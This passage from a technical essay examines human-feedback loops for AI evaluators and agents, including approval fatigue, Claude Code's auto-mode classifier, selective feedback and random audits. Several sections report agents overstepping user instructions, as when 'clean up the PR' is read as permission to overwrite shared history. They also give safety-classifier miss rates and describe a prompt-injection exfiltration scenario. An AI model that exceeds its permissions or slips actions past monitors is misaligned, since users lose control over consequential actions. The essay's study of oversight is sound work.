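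The significance tests may also count too many differences as significant. Nosov and colleagues seem to have estimated their confidence intervals from random samples of 100 notebooks, drawn with repeats from the original 50. Doubling the sample size this way makes the intervals about 30% too narrow.

These figures measure error against the experts' grades, not calibration. They also don't show how much of the improvement came from the content of the comments. The original judges were too lenient, so simply telling them to grade more strictly might have removed part of the error, but the post reports no such comparison. One would be useful because, in Jung and colleagues' experiment, examples with random labels produced most of the improvement in calibration that examples with real labels did.

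### Other ways for a judge to learn

In *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction*, Reani, Zhang and Tian (2026) built a judge that uses retrieved examples but no distilled guidelines. They needed to score 90,000 chatbot replies for qualities such as harm and empathy. Five people first rated 36 replies on seven-point scales and explained each rating. The 36 replies covered every combination of three chatbot personas, four topics and three conversation stages. For each new reply, the system finds three of the 36 that match it on persona, topic and stage, and shows them to the judge with all five people's ratings and reasons.

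On separate test replies, the judge's scores correlated closely with the average human rating for four of the five qualities (0.88 to 0.97), with average errors of 0.4 to 0.8 points. For anthropomorphism (how human the chatbot seemed), the correlation was only 0.54 and the average error was 2 points. Reani and colleagues did not compare the judge with the same judge without the examples, so it is unclear how much the retrieved reasons contributed.

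Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy*, adapted a judge using human scores without comments. They placed 32 trainable vectors, called a soft prompt, in front of the judge's written instructions. The vectors have the same form as the model's internal representations of words. Training adjusts only these vectors, until the model tends to give the scores that people gave.

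They trained four small open models on 9,615 chatbot replies, which annotators had scored for bias, toxicity and personalization. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and around 0 for chance. Training raised alpha above the level reached with a short written rubric for all 12 combinations of model and quality, though some of the starting levels were very poor. On toxicity, Llama 3.1 8B began at −0.54, partly because it applied the scale backwards. Reversing its scores alone would have raised alpha to 0.39, and giving the model the annotators' full guidelines raised alpha to 0.64. Training raised it to about 0.75.

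Janusko and colleagues call this calibration, meaning that the judge uses the rating scale as people do. They didn't test whether its confidence matches its accuracy. Nobody can read the vectors, which is also a drawback for a review loop. An operator who regrets a comment can delete it from MemAlign, but removing a label from a soft prompt would normally require retraining the prompt.

A judge can also learn by reviewing its own reasoning. In *Becoming Experienced Judges* (Jwa, Ahn and colleagues, 2025), a judge compared pairs of answers in both orders. If the verdict changed with the order, the judge wrote feedback on its reasoning and used it to revise its general instructions. On VL-RewardBench, a set of questions about images, GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict in both orders for 94.0% of pairs, up from 80.1%. The share of pairs it got right in both orders rose from 52.9% to 64.8%. The method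 raised the cost about fourfold.

Subtracting the second share from the first shows that the judge chose the wrong answer both times for 27.2% of pairs before and 29.2% after. The method resolved many inconsistent verdicts, mostly correctly, but did not reduce the consistent mistakes. Jwa and colleagues acknowledge that it can't find these without the true labels. An expert's correction is especially valuable for these mistakes because the judge's own behaviour doesn't reveal them.

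### UiPath: storing answers for the agent

A system can also reuse people's answers without changing any evaluator. UiPath's *Escalations and Agent Memory* (2025) describes this feature in a commercial platform for automating office work. When an agent needs approval or help, it sends a task to a person. If the developer has turned on Agent Memory, the platform stores the question and the response, and automatically resolves later escalations with very similar content.

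The stored question can be at most 80 characters long, and entries expire after three months. Reviewers can choose not to store an answer, which gives them some control over which decisions set a precedent.

Suppose a manager approves a refund for a damaged \$40 lamp. The question "Refund this customer for an item damaged in transit?" fits within 80 characters but leaves out the price, so a later request about a \$4,000 sofa might look like the same question. UiPath also stores supporting context, but the documentation doesn't specify how similar two cases must be for an answer to be reused. If the platform approves the sofa refund automatically, no reviewer sees the case or corrects the mistake. Even when reusing an answer is correct, it doesn't show whether the agent was right to ask.

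### When a comment makes the judge worse

The guideline about sample sizes could lead the judge to fail a correct answer to "Which hand does this pitcher throw with?", even though there is no sample size to report. MemAlign guards against such over-generalisation mainly through its example memory. An expert can pass the answer and comment that it contains no statistics, and MemAlign will then give the judge that case along with the guideline when a similar question comes up.

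The Genie Code results support this safeguard. With guidelines alone, the logging judge's error rose from 0.062 to 0.396, and the judge for evaluation metrics also got significantly worse. When examples were added to the guidelines, neither judge changed significantly. Nosov and colleagues had expected the opposite, because they thought 50 notebooks were too few to include close matches. The evidence comes from one product and its developer, but it directly compares results with and without the safeguard.

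Another option is to test each guideline before storing it. *ConMem* (2026) does this for chatbots' memories of their users. It simulates future questions where a memory could help, should make no difference or could do harm, then compares the chatbot's answers with and without the memory. Its decisions about which memories to store were right 75% of the time, or 64% when each type of decision counts equally. The test used synthetic conversations and a benchmark also called MemAlign, which is unrelated to Databricks' method. A judge's guidelines could be tested the same way, though with an error rate of one in four, a person would still have plenty to check.

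Comments can also contradict each other. One coach may want sample sizes in every answer, while another finds them distracting during a game. Both comments could become guidelines, and the judge would get both each time. In the Genie Code test, the experts disagreed most about data exploration, where the judge's error rose from 0.41 to about 0.54. The increase could be due to chance, but Nosov and colleagues suspect that the conflicting grades prevented any improvement.

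Databricks recommends feedback from several experts, but its sample code for checking a judge compares each verdict with only the first human label it finds. If two experts disagree about a case, the judge's measured accuracy depends on whose label comes first. It would be safer to have the experts grade some of the same cases and settle the differences that matter before the judge learns from them. Reani and colleagues instead showed their judge all the conflicting ratings. This preserved the disagreement, but the judge wasn't reliable on anthropomorphism, the quality their raters agreed on least.

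A guideline can also become wrong after the expert writes it. If the coaches' app starts to display the number of at-bats next to every average, answers no longer need to include it. Databricks' *Memory scaling for AI agents* describes this problem in agents with a memory, which may keep querying database tables after someone renames or deletes them. It also reports that agents have cited incorrect notebooks from earlier runs and reused the results with even more confidence.

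MemAlign's "unalign" command can remove an outdated guideline, but only after somebody notices that it is outdated. UiPath's three-month limit deletes answers automatically, including ones that are still correct, and it can leave a wrong answer in place for weeks. Databricks calls for recording where each memory came from and how current it is, and for rechecking memories regularly. None of these sources tests how many wrong verdicts such measures prevent.

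A new guideline may raise the judge's overall agreement with the expert but lower it on some kinds of answers. Suppose a test set has 80 answers with statistics and 20 without. Before the sample-size guideline is added, the judge agrees with the expert on 52 of the 80 and 18 of the 20, or 70% overall. Afterwards, it agrees on 68 and 10, or 78% overall. A developer who looks only at the total would miss that agreement on answers without statistics fell from 90% to 50%. Separate results for each kind of case would show the drop, as they did for logging in the Genie Code test.

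Separate results can't show damage to kinds of cases that the test set leaves out. Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, found that changes to a judge's rubric can pass benchmark tests yet shift the judge's verdicts on cases outside the benchmark. They also found that extra examples, several judges or more varied tests reduce this problem but don't remove it.

A judge's errors can also spread to the agent. In the baseball tutorial, an optimizer tries new prompts for the agent and keeps the one whose answers the adapted judge passes most often. In MLflow's sample result, the pass rate on new questions rises from 40% to 85%, but that same judge did the grading. If the judge wrongly required sample sizes in every answer, the optimizer could choose a prompt that makes the agent include them every time, and the pass rate would still rise. Experts would have to grade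 some of the new answers themselves to find out whether the agent had improved.

A developer can look for unexpected effects of a new guideline by running the old and new judges on a few hundred recent outputs and sending an expert those on which the verdict changed. This needs no labels in advance, but it misses mistakes that both judges make, so the expert should also see a random sample of the unchanged verdicts.

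## Claude Code: how people answer prompts and questions in use

A judge that learns from reviewers also learns their mistakes, so it matters how carefully people answer. Anthropic has published figures on this for its coding agent, Claude Code. The agent works in a programmer's terminal or editor and can edit files, run commands and connect to other services. Much of the evidence comes from a developer measuring its own product.

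### Three routes to a person

A decision can reach the user of Claude Code in three ways:

- A permission prompt stops the agent before an action. In Manual mode, Claude Code shows one before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network.
- The agent can ask a question on its own, for example when a request is vague or there are several ways to fix a bug.
- The user can interrupt the agent while it is working.

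Users can also ask for a written plan, which they approve or send back before any editing starts.

Users respond to permission prompts by approving or rejecting an action, and to most of the agent's own questions by giving a fact or making a choice. When they interrupt the agent, they often make a correction it didn't ask for. They aren't asked in any of these cases whether an evaluator's verdict was right.

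### More automatic approval and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. The Claude Code data covers whole sessions, but nearly all of them are software engineering. Data from the public API, through which other companies use Anthropic's models, covers thousands of customers but only one action at a time. The researchers couldn't read the conversations for privacy reasons, so they had Claude classify them and checked its classifications against internal data where they could.

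| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which every action is approved automatically | about 20% (under 50 sessions) | over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | about 9% |

A turn starts when the agent begins working and ends when it finishes, asks something or is interrupted. Anthropic concludes that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch the agent, intervening when something goes wrong.

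That is plausible, but there are other explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more corrections. New users also started in Manual mode by default, so some of the change may just come from people adjusting their settings. The figures on automatic approval cover only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time of the study must have averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have trusted the agent more from the start. An interruption rate also doesn't measure how many mistakes users failed to interrupt.

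On the public API, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Both figures are upper bounds, because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none.

### Questions on hard tasks

Across 500,000 sessions, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. The table gives the most common reasons, as classified by Claude.

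| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or fill in technical background | 32% |
| To collect test results or other diagnostic data | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
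| To get approval before an action | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

In the most common kind of stop, the user picks an option from a list and needn't give a reason, which is also a drawback of KnowNo. Interruptions that supply missing context may be more useful to learn from if people explain what was wrong, but the operators in the Ask2Decide study often didn't.

Anthropic takes the rise in questions as a sign that Claude has some calibration about its own uncertainty, but cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments. Suppose an agent working without help would fail 5% of simple tasks and 40% of hard ones, and it asks about 10% of the simple tasks and 20% of the hard ones. It asks more often when tasks are hard, but if it picks among the hard tasks at random, it would have failed 40% of those it asks about, the same share as among the rest. Its questions then don't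 single out the hard tasks it would get wrong, and 32% of all hard tasks still fail without a question.

A developer could test whether an agent's questions are well timed by recording when it tries to ask one and making it continue without an answer in an isolated copy of the project. If the timing is good, the agent should fail more often in these cases than on other tasks of similar difficulty. To measure calibration, the developer would also need the agent to state its probability of success.

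The number of questions also depends on product settings. According to Anthropic's documentation, auto mode, which replaces most permission prompts, encourages Claude to keep working without stopping to ask clarifying questions. Switching to auto mode could therefore reduce the number of questions without reducing the agent's uncertainty about what the user wants.

### What a 97% approval rate can mean

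Approval fatigue sets in when people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. The latter also reports that 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off.

Anthropic argues that a 97% approval rate suggests many users are approving by reflex. They may well be, but the rate alone can't establish it. Suppose 30 of 1,000 proposed actions are harmful. A perfect reviewer would reject those 30 and approve 97%. Someone who rejected 30 at random without reading would have the same approval rate but catch only about one harmful action.

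Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they do sometimes object. But rejecting a plan is also the normal way to ask for changes to it, and a plan to rebuild part of a program gives the user more to disagree with than a command to run the tests.

To tell whether people approve actions carelessly or because most of the actions are harmless, a researcher has to include some actions already known to be harmful. The researcher then counts the harmful actions that people approve and the harmless ones they reject. Both counts are necessary because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every harmful action but also blocks every harmless one.

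### Reviewers tested with harmful actions

Anthropic had a research vendor run such a test with 1,053 paid testers. The testers used Claude Code in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what was being measured. In each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command.

The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. They rejected about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, a drop consistent with approval fatigue. If reviewers missed this many errors in every case they received, the threshold corrected for reviewer error would be so low that asking would rarely be worthwhile.

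Anthropic's auto mode classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and allowed 116. People rejected only six of those 116, so a tired reviewer would have added little as a second check.

These testers had less to lose than programmers working on their own code, and the published results don't include how many harmless prompts they rejected. The experiment is still much better evidence of careless approval than the 97% figure.

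*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an independent experiment that measured both kinds of error. In it, 80 volunteers made 12 decisions each, half of them about unsafe requests. In one scenario, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The recipient is approved and the file name looks harmless, but the agent has copied raw invoice data into the file.

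Each volunteer used one of four interfaces:

| What the reviewer sees | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 0.210 |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 0.187 |
| The exact action, the user's restrictions and a full history | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 0.164 |
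| The same facts, with the combined consequence spelled out | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 0.143 |

People approved fewer unsafe requests when they were shown more evidence, but they took about twice as long. The effect of the last step, spelling out the consequence, is less certain. The adjusted estimate is a 7.9 percentage point reduction in unsafe approvals, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8.

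The Brier score measures the reviewers' confidence in their decisions. The lower score in the last row comes almost entirely from better decisions, although Hossain and colleagues describe it as better calibration. Reviewers were right 68.3% of the time with the first interface and 80.8% with the last. If they had always stated exactly those percentages as their confidence, their scores would have been 0.217 and 0.155, so their actual confidence was only slightly more informative than a constant.

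Other studies also suggest that reviewers' confidence is a poor guide to the quality of their reviews. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw coding agents. They ran tests and inspected outputs, but often failed to produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although the share of defects they found varied a lot. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that lists a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate.

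Asking less often doesn't necessarily make people more careful either. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. Some approved every action individually. Others first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something.

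The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but the share of overreach that people blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower with rules than without. They had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", so most decisions still came back to them. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went through, people had approved 133.

People who approved every action in Yan's study blocked about 60% of the overreach, and Hossain and colleagues' volunteers rejected 45% of unsafe requests even with the shortest description. Both groups did far better than Anthropic's testers. One reason may be that bad requests were common in these two studies, while Anthropic's testers saw only one planted command per session. Dangerous requests are probably rare in daily use, as they were in Anthropic's test.

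The prompt can also give a careful reviewer too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files. User review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the agent's actions had been approved automatically, and in 31 the prompt didn't show what the command would do to the files (some reports fall into both groups). For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains.

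In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people who supervised an agent on websites with manipulative designs were less likely to fall for those designs in 14 of 16 tasks, often because they stopped the agent when it did something unexpected. But they focused on the agent's path and noticed less of the rest of the page.

### A classifier in place of most prompts

Anthropic made auto mode the default on its Pro, Max and Team plans in August 2026, and its current documentation lists it as the default for terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan. In auto mode, file reads and edits inside the project mostly go ahead without a check. A second model, the classifier, reviews most other actions, such as running commands or using the network. The classifier doesn't see the agent's explanations, so they can't influence its decisions.

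When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for a safer way to continue. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, so the main automatic trigger for a prompt is repeated blocking, not low confidence in a single verdict. Users can also add rules that force a prompt for particular commands.

Anthropic's published error rates come from several tests and from more than one version of the classifier:

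| Test | Cases | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions by Anthropic employees' agents | 10,000 | 0.4% wrongly blocked |
| Real actions in which an agent overstepped its instructions | 52 | 17% missed |
| Synthetic attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 5.7% missed |
| Dangerous commands from the study with paid testers | 1,053 | 11% missed |

The 17% miss rate is based on about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. Anthropic also used these 52 cases to tune the classifier and choose its inputs, so the miss rate is probably lower than it would be on new cases. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For instance, it could treat "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

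Even a false-alarm rate of 0.4% can produce more false alarms than correct blocks if dangerous actions are rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 actions are dangerous. With a 17% miss rate, the classifier blocks about eight of them and about 40 harmless ones. Only about one block in six is correct, and users could get into the habit of overriding blocks, as they did with approving prompts.

In the announcement, Anthropic also compares sessions that its safety systems flagged for review. A model detected serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode. But users choose their mode, and the systems may flag the two kinds of session for different reasons, so the difference can't be attributed to auto mode alone.

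Anthropic acknowledged earlier that auto mode, which relies on the classifier, is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action. It still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

In the blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) agrees that constant approval prompts don't keep people safe. But he objects that the classifier still misses 11% of dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results. He worries most about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the agent in material it reads.

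Anthropic commissioned a company, Trajectory Labs, to attack three Claude models in auto mode, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded. However, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models even with permission checks turned off, so the test is little help in judging how much the classifier adds. The 720 attempts also covered only 72 scenarios, each run ten times.

Willison describes an attack that he thinks no version of auto mode could stop. A software package's instructions tell the agent to download some model files before running the tests, but the download tool secretly sends the user's data elsewhere. The command looks like a normal part of the job, so a person would probably approve it too. He prefers to limit the data and tools the agent can reach, which reduces the damage whether or not anyone recognises the attack.

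### What an approval changes later

Anthropic doesn't report that users' approvals or answers update the classifier. A user can allow a blocked action by naming it and its specific danger, but the approval normally covers only that action. A restriction such as "don't push" stays in force until the user lifts it, but the classifier rereads it from the conversation each time, so the restriction can be lost when Claude Code shortens a long conversation to save space.

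Users who want a lasting change have to save it. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, they can write rules in plain language, list the websites and storage locations they trust, or put instructions in a project file that both the agent and the classifier read. Claude Code can draft these entries from the project's files and recent commands, but a person has to accept them.

Claude Code doesn't automatically reuse a user's answers, so one careless "yes" doesn't become a permanent permission. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference, and recommends letting users distinguish between refusing a single action and ruling out a whole approach. The disadvantage of Anthropic's design is that a user could answer 50 prompts carefully and still face the same classifier the next day, unless they turned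 those answers into rules.

The classifier's developers do use some human decisions. The 52 cases of overstepping came from sessions in which an Anthropic employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. A refusal is probably a better label than an approval, because people rarely refuse out of habit. But the set leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, and the classifier may miss more than 17% of those.

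## Deferral with selective feedback: whether the evaluator becomes better calibrated

The operator answers only the cases that the system sends, which researchers call selective feedback. Any evaluator that learns from its operator therefore has a gap like the one in Anthropic's 52 cases. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard et al., 2026) studies a system that must learn its own accuracy from such answers, which also arrive late because cases wait in a queue for the experts.

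### Learning from a queue of experts

In the experiments, an LLM answers each question 20 times, and its confidence is the share of answers that match the most common one. The system then either accepts the most common answer or sends the question to an expert. It has access to the confidence level and the length of the queue, but not the question. It receives feedback on whether the answer was right only if it sends the question, and only after an expert has dealt with it. The penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a review, and 0.03 per round for each waiting question.

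If experts replied instantly, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's formula would put the threshold at 75%. A queue lowers the threshold, because each question sent now can delay later ones. The system doesn't know how accurate the LLM is at each confidence level, so it also has to work out which levels are above the threshold.

The algorithm, KL-PBD, uses a deliberately low estimate of that accuracy. Suppose experts have reviewed $N$ answers at one confidence level and a share $\hat h$ were right. KL-PBD takes the lowest accuracy $q$ that is still compatible with those reviews:

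$$\underline{h} = \min\{\,q \le \hat h : N \cdot \mathrm{kl}(\hat h, q) \le \log T + \log\log T\,\}$$

Here $T$ is the total number of questions, and $\mathrm{kl}(\hat h, q)$ measures how badly an accuracy of $q$ fits the observed share. With no reviews, the estimate is zero. For 100,000 questions and a level at which 90% of reviewed answers were right, the formula gives:

| Reviews | Estimate that KL-PBD uses |
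|---|---|
| 20 | 34% |
| 200 | 75% |
| 2,000 | 86% |

At a threshold of 75%, KL-PBD would need about 190 reviews before it stopped sending questions at this level for review. That is a lot of reviews, but a less cautious system can keep a wrong estimate indefinitely. Suppose a greedy system directly uses the observed share of correct answers as its estimate, and answers at a level are right only half the time. If the first reviewed answer is right, the estimate is 100%. The system then stops sending questions at that level for review, so it gets no further feedback that could correct the estimate.

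Saketos and colleagues measure success by regret, the extra loss compared with the best policy chosen with the true accuracies known from the start. They prove that KL-PBD's regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of questions if no accuracy is too close to a threshold, and at worst roughly with the square root of that number. In general, no algorithm can do much better.

They tested it on two sets of maths problems (GSM8K and NuminaMath) and one set of medical exam questions (MedMCQA). The datasets' answer keys stood in for experts, so the expert answers were always correct. The table gives the average regret of Qwen3-4B over 100,000 questions, where one wrong answer counts as 1.

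| Rule | GSM8K | NuminaMath | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL-PBD | 100 | 424 | 100 |
| KL-PBD+, a less cautious version | 35 | 108 | 40 |
| Greedy | 426 | 1,057 | 2,237 |
| Treat confidence as calibrated | 256 | 232 | 2,579 |

On MedMCQA, the model was right only 79% of the time even when all 20 answers agreed, so treating its confidence as calibrated worked poorly. On NuminaMath, the same approach was still beating KL-PBD after 200,000 questions. Learning from experts can therefore do more harm than good when the model's original confidence is fairly well calibrated.

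The greedy rule's results depended heavily on luck. With a smaller model on NuminaMath, its regret ranged from 11 to 10,658 across 100 runs, and the runs that sent fewer questions did worse.

Low regret doesn't require good calibration. If the threshold is 75% and a level is right 80% of the time, accepting its answers is the correct decision. A system that believes the level is right 90% of the time makes the same decision, so it has no regret there despite being overconfident by 10 points. KL-PBD's own estimates would also work poorly as probabilities, since they are too low by design. Saketos and colleagues say they evaluate learning by regret, not calibration error.

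### How reviewed cases can mislead

Suppose an evaluator gives 1,000 verdicts and sends the 200 least confident ones to an operator:

| | Verdicts | Stated confidence | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to the operator | 200 | 60% | 60% | 0 points |
| Decided automatically | 800 | 90% | 80% | 10 points |
| All verdicts | 1,000 | 84% | 76% | 8 points |

The evaluator appears perfectly calibrated when judged by the operator's answers, but its actual calibration error is 0.08, all of it from verdicts that nobody checked. Collecting ten times as many answers with the same trigger would only confirm more precisely that the 60% verdicts are well calibrated.

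Learning can hide the problem further. If stored answers raise the evaluator's stated confidence on some cases from 60% to 90%, those cases no longer reach the operator. If its accuracy on them hasn't changed, the evaluator has become more overconfident even though the operator sees fewer doubtful cases.

The reviewed cases may not even represent other cases with the same confidence. The system in the queue experiments couldn't read the questions, so the ones it sent for review were typical of their confidence level. A trigger like AURA's evaluates the action itself. Among cases with 60% confidence, it might send those with unusual data requests for review and let the ordinary ones through, and accuracy on the first group may be a poor guide to accuracy on the second.

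Feedback can also be selective because people choose what to review. According to *Quantifying and Auditing LLM Evaluation via Positive–Unlabeled Learning* (2026), annotators tend to concentrate on fluent or high-impact outputs and often leave weak or ambiguous ones unreviewed, the reverse of what a confidence trigger does. *Four Ledgers, Not One Score* (2026) describes an audit of 47 synthetic care reports in which only 22 had a usable review, and all 22 came from one cohort. The paper states that its intervals don't account for this selection.

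### Random audits and weighting

The most direct remedy is to have people check some randomly chosen verdicts that the system would otherwise decide alone. If they check 40 of the 800 and find 32 right, the estimated accuracy is 80%, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{40}} \approx 0.063$$

or about 6 points. The 95% interval runs from about 68% to 92%, so the audit can't rule out that the stated 90% is correct. With 160 checks, the standard error is about 3 points and the interval runs from 74% to 86%, which is enough to detect the overconfidence. Halving the error takes four times as many reviews.

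The audits also have to count for the right amount. Simply adding the 40 audited verdicts to the 200 that the trigger sent gives a calibration error of only 1.7 points, because the confident verdicts make up a sixth of this sample but four-fifths of the total. Each audited verdict had a 1 in 20 chance of review, so it should count 20 times. The weighted accuracy is then

$$\frac{120 + 20 \times 32}{1000} = 76\%$$

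which gives the correct gap of 8 points. Weighting takes none of the reviewers' time, but it magnifies chance. One more mistake among the 40 audits would lower the overall estimate by 2 points. It also fails completely for cases that had no chance of review, since no weight can make up for a group with no answers.

In *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026) build both remedies into the rule that decides when a person reviews a case. Their system sends every case below a confidence threshold to a person and spot-checks the rest at random. Suppose it spot-checks 5% of the confident cases, and the developer will tolerate 10% of the AI's errors escaping review. An error found by a spot check then raises the threshold 170 times as much as an error found below the threshold lowers it. The step is so large because, at a 5% checking rate, each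 error found represents about 20 errors among the confident cases.

Over time, the expected share of errors that go unreviewed settles at the chosen 10%, provided that errors keep occurring. This holds no matter how badly calibrated the confidence scores are, and even if the AI changes in response to reviews, as an evaluator with a memory can. In tests with GPT-5.4 judging whether chatbot responses were safe, the share was close to the target on one benchmark, but two of the three methods slightly exceeded it on another.

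The same weighted answers can correct the confidence scores as the system runs. Gibbs and colleagues prove that the average gap between corrected confidence and accuracy shrinks over most of the confidence scale, but the guaranteed limit on that gap falls slowly. With ten confidence groups, 5% spot checks and 95% certainty, the allowance for unreviewed cases alone is about 39 percentage points after 10,000 decisions and 4 after a million. The actual gap may be far smaller, but the main experiments report escaped errors and reviews saved, not calibration error before and after the correction.

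A developer can use a first round of audits to decide where to look next. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) examines bias in statistical results that rely on AI labels. In a pilot with 350 audited LinkedIn records, it attributes 91% of the bias to cases the AI had missed, with a 90% interval from 58% to 99%. It therefore directs the next audits to unflagged records. But a small pilot can get this share wrong. In a synthetic test where misses caused 12% of the bias, the estimate was 45% with 400 audits and still 21% with 1,500.

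Gibbs and colleagues assume that the reviewer is always right. This assumption is especially doubtful for random audits, because a reviewer who knows the evaluator was 90% confident may approve its verdict without much thought. Mixing the audits with ordinary escalations and hiding the evaluator's verdict would reduce this risk.

### Test cases that never enter memory

Random audits show how the evaluator performs now, but an audited case is no longer a fair test once the evaluator has the answer in memory. A developer therefore needs a separate set of labelled cases that the evaluator never learns from.

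It is safer to keep all the cases from one site or customer on the same side of the split. Lail held back some of the labels for each sentence pair, but that isn't enough here, because an evaluator with a memory could recognise the case. A sign-up form is also an easy test if another form from the same site is in memory.

The time these remedies take depends on the cases. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (Singh, Purwar and Srivastava, 2026) reports that reviewers spent roughly 24 to 36 minutes on each conversation. Reviewing a simple action might take two minutes.

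| Remedy, per 1,000 verdicts | Extra reviews | At 2 minutes each | At 30 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 random audits | 40 | 1.3 hours | 20 hours |
| 160 random audits | 160 | 5.3 hours | 80 hours |
| Weighting | 0 | 0 hours | 0 hours |
| 200 separate test cases | 200 | 6.7 hours | 100 hours |

The test cases need to be prepared only once, as long as the agent's work and the reviewers' standards stay the same. The system can also check the evaluator's calibration without extra reviews by recording its confidence before it sees each answer. Each answer is then a fair test of the evaluator as it was at that moment, but this check still covers only the cases people see.

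### Correcting scores with human ratings

Singh and colleagues compared three people's scores with those of GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 on 242 voice-agent conversations in retail and telecom. They propose correcting each model's scores to match the human ones, and argue that this should work best on measures that people score consistently. Their argument is reasonable, but they didn't fit or test any corrections.

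The human scores are much more consistent on some measures than others. The range across the three reviewers averaged 11% of their mean score for the accuracy of details such as order numbers, and 77% for reaching the customer's goal after a speech-recognition error. In one telecom setting, the reviewers counted an average of 1.3, 2.0 and 4.9 turns needed to recover from an error. A correction fitted to the third reviewer's count would be nearly four times as large as one fitted to the first's.

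Even when reviewers are consistent, a correction based on their scores in one setting may not work in another. People scored the safety of irreversible actions fairly consistently, but their score was 5.5 times GPT-4.1's in one telecom setting and 1.4 times in the matching retail setting. Applying the telecom correction to the retail score would give about 2.6 on a measure that can't exceed 1. Singh and colleagues also compared average scores, not scores for individual conversations, so a correction could fix the average and still be wrong about most conversations. They call this calibration, but it concerns the size of scores, not stated confidence.

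*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) tests corrected probabilities. A judge chose the better of two answers and stated its confidence. A second model, trained on labelled comparisons, learned when that confidence was too high or too low, for example when one answer was much longer. The judge didn't change. The tests used five datasets, and no prompt appeared in both training and testing.

The correction reduced the worst group's calibration error by a median of 64% when cases were grouped by answer order. The reduction was 60% when they were grouped by answer length and 46% when they were grouped by whether the answer came from the judge's own model family. Accuracy rose by about 4.6 percentage points on average. Methods that apply one correction to all cases did worse in all 14 comparisons. This is good evidence that human labels can improve calibration and accuracy together.

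However, there were far more labels than most operators could provide. The largest dataset had 73,900 comparisons, with four-fifths available for learning in each round, and its remaining error for answer order was 2.8%. On the smallest dataset, with 709 comparisons, that error was 13.4%. The labels also came from existing datasets, so no trigger had selected them.

Whether the review loop improves calibration is still an open question, because none of the works cited here measures an evaluator's calibration before and after an operator's answers to its questions enter its memory. Databricks' tests of MemAlign come close because they add experts' comments to the judge's memory, but they measure agreement or grading error, not calibration. Jung and colleagues found better calibration after adding people's preferences to a judge's prompt, but random labels produced most of the improvement.

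### An experiment that could decide it

A developer could settle the question for one agent with 3,000 of its proposed actions. The developer would randomly assign whole customers to a learning set of 2,000 actions or a test set of 1,000. Reviewers who can't see the evaluator's verdict would label every action. Each learning action needs one reviewer and a short comment, and each test action needs three reviewers. At two minutes per review, this would take about 167 hours.

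The developer would then replay the 2,000 learning cases under five conditions, each with a budget of 400 human answers:

| Condition | Cases that get an answer | What the answer changes |
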